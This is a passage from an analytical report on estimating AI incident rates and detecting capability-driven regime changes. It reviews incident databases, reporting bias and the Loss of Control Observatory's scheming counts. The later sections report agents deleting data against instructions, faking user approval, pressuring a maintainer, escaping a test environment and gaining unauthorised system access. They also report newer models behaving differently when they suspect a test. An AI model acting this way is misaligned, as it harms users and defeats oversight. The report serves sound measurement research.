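The researchers decisively rejected an ω of 1 and concluded that accidents are not independent. But a low ω can also arise if accidents are independent and their rate has fallen, so it doesn't show that one accident affects the next. The result also depends on which events count as accidents. With a broader definition, the estimate of ω was 0.684, which halves an accident's weight in less than two years. Under the stricter definition that Wheatley and colleagues recommend, only three of the original ten accidents would remain: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That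 would remove all five accidents from before 1970 and much of the evidence for a falling rate.

After Fukushima, the four estimates differ by a factor of about 60, even though they come from the same ten accidents. Most of the difference comes from the models' assumptions about how quickly old experience loses its relevance. An analyst who reports only one of these models has therefore already chosen the assumption that most affects the estimate.

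Recency weighting also has the drawback of spreading a sudden change, such as a capability jump, over several years. With an ω of 0.814 and constant exposure, data from after the jump gets only about 19% of the weight in a long record after one year, and 46% after three. If the four older incidents in the invented record are spread evenly, the model gives about 0.8 incidents a year, much closer to the pooled estimate of 0.6 than to the separate estimate of 2. Recency weighting is better suited to gradual change, or to cases where nobody knows when the change happened.

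### Letting an algorithm find the regimes

A hidden Markov model assumes that the system is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own incident rate. In every period the system may switch states, with a probability that depends only on its current state. An algorithm uses the incident counts to calculate how likely each state is at each date.

Suppose there are two states, with averages of 0.5 and 2 incidents a year, and a 10% chance of switching each year. The system was in the low state last year. If this year brings two incidents, the probability that it has moved to the high state is 28%. Three incidents would make it 61%. If two incidents are followed by two more the next year, the probability reaches 63%. These probabilities are more useful than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", but they depend on rates and a switching probability that the analyst supplied.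 With six incidents on record, estimates of those values from the same data would all be very uncertain.

Standard hidden Markov models also let the system return to earlier states. That suits a disease that flares up and dies down, but it fits capability jumps less well because deployed AI seldom becomes less capable. An analyst can allow switches in only one direction, which turns the model into a search for changepoints.

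Penalised changepoint search estimates break dates directly. It divides the record into segments, fits a constant rate to each, and chooses the division with the lowest total of misfit plus a fixed penalty for each break. Extra breaks never make the fit worse, so without the penalty the search would tend to cut the record into tiny pieces.

PELT ("pruned exact linear time") is a fast way to find the best division of a record into segments. It works forward through the record and discards any date that can no longer be the latest break in the best division. It still finds the best division exactly, and when breaks occur regularly throughout a long series, its running time grows only in proportion to the length. The usual version assumes that changes are abrupt and that observations within a segment are independent.

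Speed does not help with a short record, where the result depends largely on the penalty. Splitting the invented record at the jump reduces the misfit by 2.4. An analyst who applies the AIC penalty of 2 for the extra rate would accept the break. The Bayesian information criterion's penalty for each new parameter is the logarithm of the number of observations. With ten yearly counts and two new parameters, the rate and the break date, that penalty totals 4.6, and the analyst would reject the break. A third incident in the new year would increase the reduction in misfit to 5.1, which exceeds both penalties.

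Finding a change in the severity tail takes much more data. Lattanzi and Leonelli (2019), in *A changepoint approach for the identification of financial extreme regimes*, developed a model that estimates the break dates, the thresholds and a separate generalised Pareto tail for each regime, and quantifies the uncertainty in the dates and thresholds. They tested it on 5,000 simulated observations with two breaks, at which the shape parameter ξ rose from −0.4 to 0 and then to 0.4. About 775 observations would be expected to exceed the thresholds, including 150 in the regime with the fewest. The test therefore had a large change and many extremes, whereas two or three severe incidents after a capability jump would be too few for a similar search.

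## What can the existing AI incident records count?

Any estimate of an incident rate needs a count of incidents, and most counts of AI incidents come from news stories. People or language models sort the stories into separate incidents. Nobody knows what share of real incidents reaches the news. These records are good evidence that particular kinds of harm have happened, but weak evidence of how often.

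### How the main records are built

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI systems. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group those about the same event under one incident number. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Most contributors submit articles they come across, so coverage depends partly on what a small group of people happens to read.

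The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. The monitor can list one event more than once if articles about it appear more than four days apart, and it can count general stories about a type of harm as single incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in their study of chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained. For 2024, the same steps reduced eight matches to one.

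The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels the incidents in the AI Incident Database and adds none of its own. According to MIT, a language-model pipeline classifies every entry by cause, type of harm and severity. A trend that appears in both records is therefore only one piece of evidence.

The newest of the four, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers only AI agents, which act through tools such as email or code. A search of 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026.

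Only 184 of these records, or 38%, involve real harm. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, and this counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but this counts only as a demonstration because their report documented no harm to customers.

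Kumar and colleagues state that the registry does not support estimates of failure rates, and its mix of records explains why. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks and accidents in real use, but in only five of the 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations of the same kind, the overall share of records with harm would fall from 38% to about 24%, even if agents behaved as before.

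Comparisons between agents have the same problem. Among records in which a generative AI system itself acted, harm occurred in 8% of those about agents that need human approval and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This difference is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because only two records in the approval group come from real attacks or accidents, compared with 33 in the autonomous group, and nobody knows how many agents of either kind are in use.

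### The latest counts

The most widely quoted yearly totals come from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey that takes them from the AI Incident Database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) lists them as 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. These totals are provisional because editors keep updating the database's figures for past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025).

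There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but the AI Incident Database's incident numbers give a rough idea of its growth. The first three rows of the table come from the database's quarterly roundups, starting with Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. The last row uses the highest incident number on the database's home page in mid-November.

| Period | New incident numbers | Average per month |
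|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | at least 210 | about 60 |

Editors of the AI Incident Database number incidents in the order they add them, regardless of when the incidents happened. The editors added at least 467 numbers between February and mid-November 2026, but this figure isn't comparable to the 362 incidents counted for all of 2025. From February to April, they spent much of their effort finding older incidents that the database had missed, especially in Balkan and other non-English news. Atherton (2026) warns that such searches can produce pronounced clusters, like the reports from Kosovo in the May-to-July batch. Some of the growth in the table therefore reflects where the editors chose to look.

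The OECD monitor's running total of incidents and hazards is also growing. It had reached about 17,000 by September 2026, up from 14,530 a few months earlier. The OECD (2025) notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither the total nor the share measures risk, because the total rises with media attention and the share can fall when journalists write more about new products or stock prices.

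### Rate, exposure and the chance of being recorded

A raw count combines three factors:

recorded incidents = rate × exposure × chance that an incident is recorded

The count for 2025 was 55% higher than the count for 2024, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether the rate of incidents rose or fell. If the chance of recording an incident was the same in both years, the rate would have fallen by about 22% with a doubling of exposure and risen by about 24% with a 25% increase in exposure.

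Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass to be recorded. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If an incident had an 80% chance of passing each of these six filters, the database would contain about 26% of all incidents. If each chance rose to 90%, that share would rise to about 53%, so the recorded count would roughly double even if the rate and exposure stayed the same.

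The chance that an incident is recorded also varies greatly between harms. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user is likely to reach a database. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises some neighbourhoods in a country where few people speak English probably won't, even if it harms far more people.

If the chance that an incident is recorded stays constant, it doesn't affect the trend, because it cancels out when an analyst divides one year's rate by another's. A capability jump is likely to change that chance. A striking new model attracts journalists, and people who have read about one kind of harm may be quicker to recognise it in their own lives.

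### Reporting delay

It takes time for an incident to be reported in the news and then added to a database. The AI Incident Database publishes figures on the gap between each incident and its first report, but its editors may not find that report until months or years later.

Reporting delays vary widely in the self-driving data from Abraham and colleagues. The mean is 170 days, but the curve they fitted has a median of about 17 days and implies that 18% of reports appear more than six months after the incident. If first reports follow the same curve and incidents occur at a steady rate after a capability jump, only about 60% of the incidents in the first three months would have been in the news by the end of that period. An analyst who knew of three would divide by 0.6 and estimate that five had occurred.

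Epidemiologists call this correction nowcasting. It assumes that delays have stayed the same, but they can vary widely. In the researchers' deepfake data from after 2021, the median delay was one day, so a correction based on delays for self-driving cars would greatly overstate the number of recent deepfake incidents.

### Severity labels

The severity tail is hard to estimate from these records because they mostly rank incidents instead of recording deaths or dollar losses. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the MIT tracker's June 2026 data, which covered 1,498 incidents. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so nobody can calculate a tail index from these ratings.

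An analyst could still count the incidents with the highest rating, but a few errors would change that count a lot. For direct financial harm, 10 incidents had the top rating of 5 and 1,166 had a rating of 1. If the classifier wrongly rated 1% of those 1,166 as 5, the number of apparently severe incidents would more than double. Giudici and colleagues warn that severity information in incident databases is often noisy. The scale may also be changing, since MIT describes 13 categories of harm and the June data had ten.

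The severity labels on the self-driving incidents are even less useful. Of the 75 incidents that Abraham and colleagues analysed, 72 were rated negligible or minor, three substantial, and none severe. Yet people died in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. The ratings came from a field about national security, which the researchers think reflects regulatory or social impact more than injury. One of the three "substantial" incidents consisted of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented what its software could do.

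### A check against official collision reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a news-based record with an official one. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. Over the 85 months they compared, the monthly count peaked at four in the database and 22 in the official reports.

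The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised it only to 0.199, and it was not statistically significant at any delay up to six months.

The correlation of 0.123 is weak partly because the numbers are small. If journalists had reported a random 6% of about ten collisions a month, and the official count had a standard deviation of 5, the expected correlation between the two counts would still be only about 0.36. The 95% interval around 0.123 runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, so the database probably tracked the official count somewhat less well than a random sample would have.

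The two records also cover different events. The database includes incidents outside California, incidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision, and cases with no collision, so the low correlation does not measure biased reporting alone. But anyone who used the database to track collisions in California would face both the biased reporting and the difference in coverage.

The researchers also assigned each month in each record to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of that record's counts. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

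Much of the disagreement came from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no incidents. The official record had at least one incident every month, so the phases could not match in those 46. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance, so the database was slightly informative when it had any incidents.

The database also missed most of the changes in the official record. A changepoint search found five shifts in the official collision counts and three in the database, and only two of the dates matched. The clearest example is Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its official collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, the average number of incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than the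 six months before, which the researchers attribute to press coverage.

Official mileage also made it possible to calculate a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents, and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which would take it from about 2.2 to 1.1 over four years.

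The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and its 95% interval includes a substantial rise. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing deployment, not growing risk, accounts for the incidents. That may well be right, but these data don't establish it, partly because the incidents come from several places while the miles come only from California. The flat count also depends on the period and the model. When the researchers fitted a different model to the whole series from 2014, they found a significant rise of about 44% every three years.

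### Harms with no official count

Self-driving cars should be among the easier AI systems to monitor, because a few companies operate them, crashes are visible, and miles driven are a good measure of exposure. Fraud, chatbot harms and failures of AI agents have few of these advantages, and there is no official count to check their records against. The errors in these records may be smaller or larger than those for cars, since some of the records contain more incidents and journalists choose stories about them differently. Still, given the self-driving comparison, an analyst should not treat a rise or break in a news-based count as a change in the incident rate unless other evidence supports it.

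Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more by reading the individual reports. Using only the database, they picked out Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They say these events help identify two of the most important breaks in the official record. This is encouraging, but it was not a blind test, because the same paper had already analysed the official data. They also acknowledge that the events mark changes in deployment, and therefore in exposure, rather than in the underlying risk.

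A news-based record can still provide a lower limit. If it contains ten confirmed and distinct incidents of some kind, at least ten happened. For private harms, the true number may be far higher. Mengesha and colleagues found only a handful of individual chatbot cases in the databases for 2025, while they estimated 4 million bad conversations. The databases don't show how many of those conversations led to severe harm.

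### Perception thresholds

Flood hydrologists also have to deal with periods when nobody was measuring. One remedy is the perception threshold, the size above which someone would have recorded an event. To set one for missing snowmelt floods at West Point on the Elkhorn River, Christensen and Hayes looked up official information on how different water levels affect the area, then converted a level into a flow. A year with no recorded flood then counts as a year in which the flow stayed below the threshold, rather than as a gap in the data.

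The same approach suits severe AI incidents, because journalists miss many small ones but would almost certainly report a driverless bus crash that killed ten people. Suppose that a complete record covers two years and contains four incidents above some size u. In the eight years before that, only incidents at least ten times larger would have made the news, and none did. If the true rate was two incidents a year throughout, the eight quiet years provide useful evidence about the severity tail:

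| Tail index | Expected incidents above 10u in eight years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 4% |

The quiet years favour the lighter tail by a factor of about 13. Discarding them would lose that information, and treating them as years with no incidents of any size would wrongly cut the estimated rate from 2 a year to 0.4.

The method works only if people recognise AI's role in the event. A flood is easy to recognise, but investigators may never connect a death to months of chatbot conversations, or a power cut to a faulty automated decision. AI's role can be missed even when many people die, because a disaster can receive enormous coverage without anyone mentioning the software involved.

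The threshold also varies between countries and over time. An English-language search could easily have missed the incidents that editors later found in Balkan news. An analyst can limit the estimate to countries and harms with dependable coverage, then repeat it with a higher threshold to see whether the result changes. Even then, the quiet years are relevant only if they belong to the same regime.

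### What will reporting duties add?

Laws now require some companies to report incidents directly to governments. The EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. For high-risk systems, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition of an incident.

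These duties should shorten delays and make the count less dependent on journalists for the incidents they cover. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems also asks when the incident began, when someone detected it and which software version was involved. Officials could use those details to work out whether an incident belongs before or after a capability jump.

Outside analysts may gain much less. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure. The two state laws apply to only a few frontier developers and mainly cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Even a complete set of these reports might contain too few incidents to show a trend. The EU definition covers more kinds of harm but mostly excludes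 near misses, which have helped nuclear researchers track changes in risk when accidents were too rare to show them.

Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. Some harms leave no trace in a company's systems, so the company learns of them only if a user, relative or journalist reports them.

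Incident reports alone also don't show how much a system was used. California's driving data can be used to calculate an incident rate only because companies must also report their mileage. The equivalent for chatbots and agents would be requiring companies to report the number of conversations or hours of work for each model version.

A new duty to report incidents will create a break in the record. If journalists found three incidents in the year before the duty began and a regulator receives ten reports in the first year after, the increase may come entirely from better reporting. An analyst can start a new series when the duty begins, or compare only incidents large enough that the press would have reported them in either year.

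## Have AI incident rates changed when capabilities jumped?

Some counts of AI incidents have risen several-fold while AI capabilities were improving quickly. In the best-documented case, reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes rose almost fivefold in about four months. None of these records shows that incidents per use increased, because use is poorly measured and people's willingness to report incidents may also have changed. Severe incidents are too rare in these records to compare periods usefully.

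### Where does one regime end?

To compare incident rates before and after a jump, an analyst first has to decide which systems belong on each side. The boundary could be a score on a general capability index, the release of a new model or a change in how people use AI, and each would divide the incident record differently.

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI later reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of ordinary progress. With an index like this, an analyst can put models from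 different companies in the same class and define a jump before looking at any incidents, for example as a gain of at least seven points in a single release.

But the highest score describes the best model available, which may not be the one most people use. An average over many benchmarks can also hide the change that matters, because a model could become much better at breaking into computer systems while its average score rose only slightly.

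Model releases have the advantage of exact dates, but they are frequent. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists nine widely used models released between November 2025 and March 2026. Almost any break in an incident count from those months would fall within a few weeks of a release, so this timing is weak evidence that the new model caused the break.

The shift from chat to agents probably matters more for severe harm, because an agent can delete a database by itself, while a chatbot mostly does harm through what a person does with its answer. The same list includes OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running models as agents, which appeared in November 2025. It gave people a new way to use models without changing the models, so it would not appear as a boundary in a capability index or a list of model releases. A change in use has no clear date. The shift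 to agents also changes the natural unit of exposure from conversations to hours of agent work, and outsiders rarely have figures for either.

The most useful classes therefore combine the model's age with how it is used, such as "older model in chat" and "newer model as an agent". An index score can help show which models count as newer.

### Adding up the classes

Old and new systems run side by side, so the total frequency is a sum over classes:

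total frequency = E₁r₁ + E₂r₂ + E₃r₃ + …

E is the yearly exposure of a class, and r is its incident rate. In the invented example below, every rate stays constant, and the new model causes half as many incidents per hour of chat as the old one.

| Class | Incidents per million hours | Million hours, year 1 | Million hours, year 2 | Incidents, year 1 | Incidents, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
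| Old model in chat | 0.02 | 90 | 60 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| New model in chat | 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| New model as an agent | 0.2 | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Total | | 101 | 180 | 2.1 | 6.2 |

The expected number of incidents almost triples because total use grows by 78% and the average rate rises by 66%, from 0.021 to 0.034 per million hours. The average rises because agents account for more of the use. An analyst with only the totals would conclude that AI had become more dangerous per hour, even though the rate had not risen in any class.

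The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the agents' rate had risen, the analyst would need to ask whether it will keep rising. If only the mix has changed, next year's total depends mainly on how many hours agents work.

### Deepfakes after March 2022

Deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI, seem a good candidate for a jump. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents and found a break in March 2022. They describe the change as irreversible, unlike the rises and falls they saw for self-driving cars. MIT, whose tracker draws on the same AI Incident Database, also finds that the share of reported incidents involving systems that generate video, voice or images has risen sharply since 2022, to around half.

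The timing of the break, March 2022, somewhat weakens the explanation that AI capabilities caused it. The popular image generator Stable Diffusion came out five months later, in August. A fake video of Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender spread online in March, and journalists may have started paying more attention to deepfakes.

To estimate a rate, the researchers needed to measure how many deepfakes people were making. They used the number of GitHub stars on eight major open-source projects, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. Users give stars to bookmark software projects. This is a weak proxy because a star doesn't show that anyone used the software, and people can make any number of fakes with a commercial voice-cloning service without adding a star. If the number of deepfakes had grown tenfold while the weighted stars only doubled, a constant rate of incidents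 per deepfake would look like a fivefold rise.

Their correction for media attention could err in the opposite direction, by removing part of a genuine rise. It uses Google searches for "deepfake" to remove increases that come from publicity, but a real wave of deepfake fraud would also make people search for the word.

The evidence for a sharp break is weaker than the precise date suggests. Abraham and colleagues chose PELT, a penalised changepoint search, after seeing that the deepfake series appeared to have shifted permanently. PELT assumes abrupt changes, so it can report one or more sharp breaks when growth was gradual. Their second method, which groups months by risk level and trend, uses the same series, so errors in that series affect both methods.

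Media coverage can also lead to more coverage. The AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post, and four days later the *Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study. Reported deepfake incidents have clearly become more common, but these data can't show whether the average deepfake has become more likely to cause harm.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

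The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Its researchers look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also count behaviour that is only misaligned or only covert, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction to stop.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues count incidents using posts on X in which people share screenshots or transcripts of their own conversations with AI, rather than news stories. They collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. A total of 895 posts scored at least 5, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

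In one incident, Claude invented a message from the user approving a website's deployment, deployed the site, and then claimed the user had written the message. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers use this number to measure how much people were discussing scheming.

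The rise in the count is far too large to be due to chance. A test comparing the daily counts in the two periods gave a p-value of about 5 in a trillion. A Poisson regression over the whole period estimated growth at about 47% a month. After the researchers controlled for the volume of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI, the estimate fell to about 27% a month (a daily trend of 0.008, down from 0.013). A version that allowed for extra day-to-day variation gave a p-value of 0.006. These tests show that the number of qualifying posts grew faster than the discussion around them, but they can't identify the cause.

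The 0–9 score measures how strong the evidence is, not how much harm occurred. About three quarters of the incidents (516 of 698) scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. Slightly better screenshots could therefore move many posts over the cutoff even if agents behaved as before. According to the scoring instructions, the scores that should reliably indicate trends are 7 to 9, but only 30 incidents scored that high.

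The classifier may also have let in many false cases. In a test on 52 posts, it agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to measure a small error rate. Even with no false alarms among 52 ordinary posts, the upper limit on the error rate would be 5.8% by the rule of three. An error rate of 0.2% across the 183,420 posts would produce about 370 false cases, or two fifths of the 895.

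False alarms could explain the growth only if their rate per post rose, for example because posts about agents are easier to mistake for scheming. At a constant rate, false alarms would rise only 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts. If 30 of the first 65 incidents were false, about 51 of the last 319 would be too, and genuine incidents would have risen from 35 to 268, almost eightfold.

The later figures don't continue the trend smoothly. The Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026) gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July, and a running total of 1,664 by 9 August. The average for the 30 days to 7 August was 11.3 a day, just above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. June's average was 5.3 a day, so the daily rate roughly halved between March and June, then roughly doubled in July.

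### Why did the count rise?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more use of AI agents, worse behaviour per use or more reporting could each explain the increase. They say they cannot separate these causes because they lack the total number of interactions.

Use certainly grew, but it's hard to say by how much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that enterprise spending on frontier AI rose by more than 300% in 2025. A fourfold yearly increase equals about a 1.6-fold increase over the four months between the midpoints of the observatory's first and last periods. Use of agents may well have grown faster than spending, especially after OpenClaw appeared.

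The next table shows how much depends on this number, assuming that people became 1.7 times as likely to post about an incident, in line with the rise in discussion.

| Growth in agent use over four months | Implied change in incidents per use |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | up 80% |
| 2.9-fold | none |
| 5-fold | down 42% |

All three rows are plausible, so the 4.9-fold rise doesn't reveal whether agents became better or worse behaved.

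The assumption about posting is also uncertain. The 1.7-fold rise covers all sorts of posts about scheming, including vague complaints, and people who had a real incident on their screen may have become much more likely to share it. One story, about an OpenClaw agent that deleted hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 qualifying posts. The researchers merged those posts into one incident, but they could not remove any effect the story had on other users' decisions to post their own. Agents also tend to leave logs of what they did, which are better evidence than someone's memory of a chat.

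The fall between March and June is good evidence that something other than capability affects the count, since deployed AI did not become half as capable in those months. Perhaps people lost interest in posting, or developers fixed some common failures. The July rise could also have a cause outside the models, such as that month's news of an AI model hacking another company. A record that halves and doubles within a few months can't support a claim that a particular model release doubled the rate.

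Most of the 2026 posts came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The count therefore covers coding agents far better than it covers AI in hospitals, for example.

### Do newer models behave better?

A more capable model can also cause fewer incidents per use. Developers train each generation to avoid known failures, and a better model is less likely to misread an instruction. OpenAI's results on difficult mental-health conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues used for their chatbot estimate, improved sharply during 2025. Trout and colleagues cite benchmarks on which successive models have become more honest and less harmful, but they add that consistency and robustness have improved more slowly than capability.

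The UK AI Security Institute has more direct evidence because it put different models in the same situation. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often.

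A replay avoids the main problems with the observatory's count, since the number of runs is known and nobody has to decide whether to report what happened. But the newer models' output also more often included statements that they were being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the runs it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as possible tests. If it classifies 10% of runs as possible tests, it attacks in 18% of all runs. If a newer model classifies 60% of runs as possible tests, the figure falls to 8%, even though the newer model would behave just as badly in a real situation.

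The replays also cover only one scenario, in which the model had internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. They are reasonable evidence that a newer model can be safer at a given task, but they provide little evidence about the incident rate in ordinary use, where newer models also get harder tasks and wider access.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses?

Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and AI researchers, argue that AI incidents are falling relative to use while the largest losses are growing. Nuclear accidents appear to have followed a similar pattern after the reforms of the 1980s. If AI incidents are following it too, an insurer would face fewer claims per customer but a greater chance of a ruinous one.

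For the first half of the claim, they compare an index of incidents with an index of use. The result depends heavily on which incidents they include. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If use grew fourfold, as enterprise spending did, recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 61%. But the observatory's count rose 4.9-fold in four months. At the fourfold annual pace, spending would have grown only 1.6-fold in that time, so the observatory's incidents per unit of spending roughly tripled.

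Neither calculation is a good estimate of the true rate. The database's contributors probably didn't quadruple their capacity to find and submit stories in a year. If the share of incidents they recorded fell by 61%, the true rate didn't change. If people became more eager to post, the observatory recorded a growing share of incidents. Incidents per use may be falling for many familiar failures, but the evidence for a general decline is weak.

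Trout and colleagues base the second half of the claim on examples, contrasting invented refund policies in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The contrast holds for language models, but self-driving systems had already been involved in deaths years earlier. The worst cases are also a poor measure of severity, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even when the severity distribution stays the same. If losses follow a Pareto tail with an index of 1.4, a fourfold increase in incidents makes the typical largest loss about 2.7 times bigger. With an index of 0.74, it becomes about 6.5 times bigger.

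An analyst would need roughly 80 losses above the threshold in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the tail index from 1.4 to 0.9, which would mean the tail had become heavier. A handful of lawsuits is too small a sample to show this.

Both trends could appear even if no class of system changed. In the invented example above, suppose the new model's chat use had grown to 500 million hours in the second year instead of 100 million. There would then be 10.2 incidents in 580 million hours. The average rate would be 15% lower than in the first year, but there would be almost five times as many incidents. Agents' share of the incidents would rise from about 10% to 39%, so if their incidents were worse than those in chat, the typical incident would become more severe.

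There is still a good argument that the largest possible losses are growing. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, and companies are likely to trust more capable agents with more valuable work. Over 80% of deployments also depend on three model providers, so one flaw could affect a large part of the economy at once. A heavier tail would not be surprising, but this is a prediction based on how people are using AI, and the loss data have not shown it.

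Whether risk has risen also depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose that over a year the chance of a serious failure per task halves from 1% to 0.5%, while tasks become eight times longer and each failure costs eight times as much. The expected loss then quadruples per task but halves per hour of work.

### What the records contain on severe incidents

Most incidents in the observatory's data are minor. Eastern Eye describes an agent that removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list so its user could get a place. The worst cases in *Scheming in the wild* include a coding agent that destroyed a system holding two and a half years of student work, another that caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, and a third that sent about $270,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger. A lawsuit also alleges that an OpenAI chatbot reinforced the delusions of a person involved in a murder-suicide.

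The researchers say that ordinary errors could explain many of the worst cases at least as well as scheming. That distinction matters much less for a count of severe incidents than for research on scheming, because the count should include harmful mistakes too.

The observatory's classifier gives each post a separate harm score, but the published results include no breakdown of these scores. The classifier's instructions also describe seven levels of harm, up to "catastrophic", while the required output format allows only five, up to "very high". Later press reports of a growing share of "higher severity" incidents don't supply the missing harm data, because according to Eastern Eye that label reflects the degree of deception or misalignment. An agent that tells an elaborate lie about a trivial task could therefore rank above one that deletes a company's records by mistake.

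Machine-written summaries can make the record look worse. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an automated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records press coverage of July's roughly 300 cases as a single incident and describes the harms as "direct and significant". But the observatory itself stresses that most cases caused no significant harm.

Suppose the alleged murder-suicide is the only one of the 698 incidents that involved a death. If fatal incidents made up the same share of the total each month, the expected number would be 0.09 in the first month and 0.46 in the last. Even after this fivefold rise, the chance of seeing at least one in the last month would be only 37%. The observatory could therefore miss a fivefold increase in fatal incidents.

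The researchers found no catastrophic incidents during the five months. By the rule of three, that excludes only rates above about seven a year, and only for incidents that people would have recognised as involving AI and posted about on X.

The strongest sign of a new regime is a few incidents that became public in the summer of 2026. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and hacked another company, according to the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, describes three incidents reported by Anthropic in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to organisations' production systems. With the UK institute's test, that makes at least five cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* raises the question of whether the leading developers have crossed a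 shared capability threshold.

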